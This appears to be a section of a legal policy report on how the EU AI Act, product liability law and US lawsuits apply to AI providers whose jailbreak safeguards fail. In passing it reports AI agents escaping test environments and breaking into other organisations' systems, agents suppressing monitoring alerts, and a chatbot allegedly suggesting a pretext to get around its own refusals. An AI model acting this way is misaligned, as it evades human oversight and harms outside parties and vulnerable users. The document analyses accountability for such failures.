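A company that builds a product on another firm's model, without significantly modifying the model, is the provider of an AI system. It owes the duties that apply to systems, such as the ban on making sexual images without consent and, from December 2027, the security rules for high-risk uses. It doesn't owe the duties in Article 55. However, if the model's developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the company brings a product containing the model there anyway, the company counts as the model's provider.

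This division leaves both companies with incomplete information. The model's provider may never see the product's users, even though it knows how the model's safeguards work. The downstream company sees those users but can't inspect or retrain the model. It can complain to the AI Office if it believes the provider is breaking the Act, but it has to notice the problem first.

Contracts can fill some of these gaps. Samwald and colleagues recognise that signatories and downstream companies may cooperate by agreeing to share information about systemic risk. A useful contract would list forbidden uses, require the downstream company to impose the same rules on its customers, and set a deadline for telling the provider about jailbreaks and any resulting harm. Without such a deadline, a downstream company could wait three months to tell the provider, which could then report three months late without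 breaking the Code.

The contract should also cover serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, because the Commission's guidelines treat these as reportable under the Act as well as the Code.

Contracts are much less effective for open-weight models. A licence can prohibit cyberattacks, but the developer often doesn't know who has downloaded the model, and criminals won't report their own misuse.

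### Who answers for the software around a model?

Riegler and colleagues argue that the Act overlooks whoever builds the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, divides up its work and checks its results. Their main evidence is the experiment in which a very small model found all nine planted flaws when run in a purpose-built harness, but only zero to two, depending on the test, without the handmade parts. The harness combined several copies of the model with pattern-matching rules, handmade test inputs and a tool that detects crashes.

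The full pipeline ran in about four minutes on an ordinary laptop. The rules and handmade inputs accounted for seven of the nine successes. The only success credited to the model itself repeated something another component had already found.

The score of nine is weak evidence of how the system would perform on real software, because the researchers had refined the harness through five versions against the same nine flaws. The gap between the two results is better evidence that a harness can supply most of a system's ability. The experiment used only one size of model, so it can't show whether harnesses matter more than models. Riegler and colleagues also cite AgentFlow, a project in which the same model succeeded on 20% to 80% of a set of programming tasks, depending on the harness.

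From this they conclude that whoever controls a system and can foresee what it will do should have the duty to assess its dangerous abilities. They point out that the Cyber Resilience Act already makes manufacturers responsible for the security of the components they use in their products, including free software, and that EU product liability law follows a similar principle. But a harness builder isn't the model's provider, and the one-third test can't make it one because a harness uses no training computation. If the builder uses the harness only internally, it may not be the provider of an AI system either.

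The claim is strongest for internal tools. A company that sells a product containing a harness does have a role under the Act, as the provider of an AI system. But unless the system is high-risk, that role brings no general duty to test whether the harness has made a harmless model dangerous. The Code partly fills this gap by requiring model providers that sign it to test their models with tools at least as good as those they expect in real products. However, they can't anticipate every harness, and a small model like the one in the experiment would fall outside Article 55 anyway.

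A critic could reply that adding another responsible party would make matters worse. After a harmful jailbreak, the model's provider could blame the harness, the harness builder could blame the model, and the company that sold the product could say it had relied on both. Legal scholars call this the problem of many hands. The critic would have the law hold one company responsible, preferably the model's provider, which usually has the most money and expertise.

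Riegler and colleagues accept that responsibility can become diluted, but see this as a reason to assign it according to who actually has control. They would keep duties on the model's provider, including to test the model thoroughly before an open release and to disclose how it did so. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that disclosure by providers is enough when responsibility is fragmented.

Making the model's provider solely responsible works reasonably well for a hosted model, which the provider can monitor and repair, but badly for an open-weight model, because the provider may not know that a harness exists. If responsibility is shared, the companies may blame each other. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by giving each company a separate task, so that neither could excuse skipping its own test by pointing to the other's. The model's provider would test the model and its resistance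 to fine-tuning before release, and the harness builder would test the finished system and report the results.

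## Penalties and liability when safeguards fail

A provider that neglects its jailbreak safeguards risks fines and compensation claims from people harmed as a result. In the EU, the European Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. Victims there must seek compensation in national courts. In the United States, families and state attorneys general have sued under general laws on defective products and unfair business practices.

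### How the Commission can act

The European Commission usually starts by requesting information. Under *Article 91*, it may ask for the documents a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to check compliance. For jailbreaks, that could include red-teaming results, reports from outside researchers and records of how long each fix took. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

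The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. The Commission can demand the source code, the weights and as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. This is useful for jailbreak tests, because a provider that could read the testers' prompts could block those exact prompts before the evaluation ended.

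The Commission may appoint outside experts and will probably need them, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Many skilled jailbreak testers work under contract for providers, so the rule could shrink an already small pool of candidates.

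The next step is to request changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds:

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- measures to reduce risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

The first item omits Article 55, which contains the duties most relevant to jailbreaks. The Commission therefore appears to need an evaluation before it can require a better classifier, although the text sets no such condition for a withdrawal. In practice it would probably evaluate the model before a withdrawal too, because it would struggle to show that the withdrawal was "necessary and appropriate" without knowing whether a fix would be enough. A provider can also offer commitments, such as retraining a classifier by a certain date, which the Commission can make binding.

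The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures in an emergency, including keeping a model off the market, on preliminary evidence of a breach. The Commission could use this power if a jailbreak that elicits help with biological weapons were spreading quickly. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures, so a provider might argue in court that the Commission gave itself a power the Act doesn't grant.

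Fines come under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

0.03 × €500 million = €15 million

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €300 million. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory pay €15 million, three quarters of its turnover, but the fine must be proportionate.

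The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Before it imposes a fine, it sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission generally has five years to act, and for a continuing breach this period starts when the breach ends. Each investigative step restarts the period, normally up to a total of ten years.

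### A provider that leaves a known jailbreak open

Suppose a provider with a turnover of €2 billion has signed the Code of Practice. On 1 March, a researcher reports a universal jailbreak that makes the provider's chatbot give detailed help with biological weapons. Engineers reproduce the result two days later and propose a new classifier that would be ready in April. Managers postpone it because it would also block questions from paying customers who work in biology. In September the jailbreak still works, though no one is known to have been harmed.

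The provider has probably breached Article 55(1)(b), the duty to mitigate systemic risks. It hasn't breached the duty to report serious incidents, because none has occurred.

The Commission would have to prove that the jailbreak created a systemic risk and that the provider at least should have known about it and dealt with it. The researcher's email, the engineers' test and the managers' decision would provide most of the evidence for the second point. To prove the first, evaluators could run the jailbreak and compare the model's answers with those it gives without safeguards. The Model Report would also help. If the provider relied on its classifiers there to justify the release, a jailbreak that defeats them removes much of that justification.

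The provider could argue that its other safeguards kept the risk acceptable, for example because reviewers would have caught anyone who used the technique, or because the answers contained errors that made them useless. It would need test results to support either claim. This would be a better defence than pointing out that nobody can stop every jailbreak, which explains why the weakness existed in March but not why it was still there in September. The provider could also argue that it needed those months to build a classifier that spared legitimate researchers, but the record of the managers' decision would undermine this unless work on the classifier had begun.

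The maximum fine would be €60 million. Signing the Code could help or hurt the provider. The Commission must take Code commitments into account when setting a fine, but Measure 4.2 required the provider to act once it could no longer consider the risk acceptable.

If the provider left the researcher's email out of its answer to an information request, the Commission could fine it for that alone. The omission would be much easier to prove, because officials wouldn't have to show how dangerous the jailbreak was.

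The provider might install the classifier on the day the Commission's first letter arrives. In Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says the power to restrict models has a similar weakness, because providers can say that they have fixed the problem or moved to another model. Installing the classifier that late might make an order pointless, but it wouldn't prevent a fine for the six months of delay.

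The European Commission would first have to learn of the jailbreak. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool that engineers could use, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies that build on the model can report suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55 through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

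### The first inquiries

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor use of their models. The last two subjects are directly relevant to jailbreaks, so the replies could give officials their first systematic comparison of how companies look for misuse.

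A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, after several companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems. The Commission also told Soares that providers' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired.

By mid-October, the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the office considered insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

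On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) still described the investigations as planned. The Commission can use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 without opening formal proceedings, so opening them would mean it was considering a fine.

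### The research exemption

In the incidents, agents left their test environments without any user jailbreaking them, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, quoted in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On a literal reading, a model that its developer never releases isn't a general-purpose AI model under the Act, so Article 55 doesn't apply to it.

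The Commission's view that duties begin with the main training run is easier to defend for a model that later goes on sale, because officials can look back at how the provider developed and tested it. The view seems to conflict with the definition when a model never leaves the laboratory. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts haven't agreed how far the AI Office's powers reach before a model is released. People familiar with the planned investigations suggested to Bloomberg that the incidents could instead be treated as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

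The exemption matters much less for jailbreaks, because most of them involve released models. A provider that skips adversarial testing and then releases its model has breached Article 55(1)(a) on either reading. The exemption could protect a provider whose own staff jailbreak an unreleased model. It could also protect a provider that lends a prototype to a few outside testers, if lending it doesn't count as placing it on the market.

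The investigations could still settle some questions that would come up in a jailbreak case, such as what the Commission regards as negligent, how many warnings a company can miss, and how much credit it gets for cooperating. But they won't show how well a safeguard has to resist someone trying to defeat it.

### Compensation in the EU

A fine doesn't compensate victims. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, updates the EU's rules on compensating people harmed by defective products. The new rules cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Fable 5, released in June, therefore falls under the 1985 rules unless Anthropic later changes it enough to make it legally a new product.

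Under the directive, a victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim, so in the hypothetical case of the hospital attacked by criminals using a jailbroken model, an injured patient could sue, but the hospital couldn't recover its own losses under the directive.

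The recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* treat software as a product even if people use it only through the cloud, so a hosted chatbot is covered. But they exclude information, and a provider could argue that the chatbot's answer was only information, like a passage in a book. The victim would reply that the defect was in the safeguards, which are software. The victim's argument seems stronger, because the complaint is that the system failed to refuse, whatever the answer contained.

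A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances. That description fits a child talking a chatbot out of a refusal well, but it fits poorly when someone spends a week extracting instructions for a weapon, even though providers foresee such attempts and test for them.

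Under Article 13 of the directive, if a defect and a third party's act both caused the damage, the third party's act doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, even if it was a deliberate attack. The hospital's patient could claim the full amount from the provider, which could try to recover some of it from the criminals. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so a user who jailbreaks a chatbot and is hurt by the result has a weaker claim than a bystander.

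The third-party rule applies only after the victim has proved a defect, and a single successful jailbreak isn't enough proof, because the public can't reasonably expect complete resistance. The patient would have a strong case if the attackers used a universal jailbreak the provider had known about for six months, and a weak one if they invented a new technique. Courts can order the provider to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

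Providers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although a country may choose not to allow it. A court would have to decide whether the defect is the particular jailbreak technique, which may have been unknown, or the model's general weakness to persuasion, which the whole industry knows about. Gori mentions another defence, that a product left its manufacturer's control against the company's will. That could matter for an escaped agent, but hardly for a chatbot the company offered to the public.

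### When the user broke the terms

American companies can also argue that the user caused the harm by breaking the terms of service. OpenAI did so after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged and helped their son.

In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and argued that Adam had misused it. Its terms required minors to have a parent's consent and prohibited using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The company also said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

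The family's lawyers replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had designed it to work. The parents alleged that the chatbot itself had suggested a pretext under which it would answer, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations.

The misuse defence has weaknesses regardless of how that case is decided. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse completely defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. A provider that trains and tests its model against a particular pretext, and bans that pretext in its terms, has plainly foreseen it. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages, because California juries divide responsibility according to fault.

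A contract also doesn't limit a provider's liability to people who never agreed to it, such as patients harmed when a criminal uses a jailbroken chatbot to attack a hospital. Even when users have agreed, California law lets minors cancel most contracts. In the EU, the Product Liability Directive prevents companies from using contracts to exclude liability to victims.

The defence is more persuasive against an adult who worked hard to defeat a strong safeguard and was hurt by the result. Few people would blame the provider if its classifiers had withstood 30 hours of expert attack. A refusal that users can bypass with a simple excuse offers little protection to those who need it most, even if the terms ban bypassing it.

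The number of such suits is growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate cases against OpenAI on one day in October 2026, and that the complaints share large passages.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader case on 16 November over OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's security practices.

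The state relies on two general legal theories: public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, and California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

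The state also seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents, the penalty would be trivial:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If it instead counted a million customers who had relied on misleading statements, the penalty would be $5 billion.

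If the nuisance theory succeeds, states could try it against a company that leaves a dangerous jailbreak unfixed. SB 53 doesn't normally require a developer to report a jailbreak that nobody has used. A nuisance claim would fill that gap because it can rest on a danger to the public. But the case would be harder to prove than the one against OpenAI, whose own agents did the damage at Hugging Face during its tests. In a jailbreak, a stranger chooses to misuse the product. The claim about misleading statements would be easier to apply to jailbreaks. A company that advertises strong safeguards while it knows of a working universal jailbreak could face that claim whether or not anyone has used the jailbreak.

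### Do penalties discourage companies from looking?

Penalties make weak safeguards more expensive, but they can also make it expensive to find and admit a weakness. Suppose a company cares only about money. It will look for a jailbreak, disclose it and repair it if:

cost of repair + cost of disclosure < chance of detection × penalty

If the penalty is €60 million and there is a 10% chance that somebody else exposes the jailbreak, a company that doesn't look for it faces an expected penalty of €6 million. A €4 million repair is worthwhile if disclosure costs nothing. If disclosure adds €3 million in expected fines, lawsuits and lost sales, the total is €7 million and the company does better by not looking. Doubling the chance of exposure to 20% would raise the expected penalty to €12 million and make looking worthwhile again. A larger fine could have the same effect, but only if it didn't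 also apply to companies that come forward.

California prosecutors have given companies reasons to fear disclosure. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own publications against it, including its report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. But publishing less would have worsened another allegation in the complaint, that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 losses of control over its agents and later admitted more than 80 to investigators. The US order against Fable 5 is probably a stronger deterrent, because losing a main product for weeks can cost a company more than a fine.

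Some legal rules reduce the advantage a company gains from not knowing about its model's weaknesses. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, failing to test is itself a breach, and the Commission can fine providers for negligent as well as intentional breaches. Under the Product Liability Directive, a company is liable for a defect even if it didn't know about it. American law does less to discourage ignorance. California juries can add punitive damages if a company consciously disregarded a danger, and an internal test report that managers ignored is good evidence of that. Such damages are justified when a company leaves a known jailbreak unfixed, but they also give companies a reason not to test.

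The Commission could improve these incentives by promising much lower fines to providers that find a jailbreak, report it promptly and repair it. Under EU competition law, the first cartel member to confess can avoid a fine entirely. Article 101 of the AI Act contains no such programme, but it requires the Commission to consider the gravity and duration of a breach, which leaves room for a published discount. Providers that conceal a universal jailbreak or leave it open should get no discount, and the fine for concealment should exceed what the repair would have cost.
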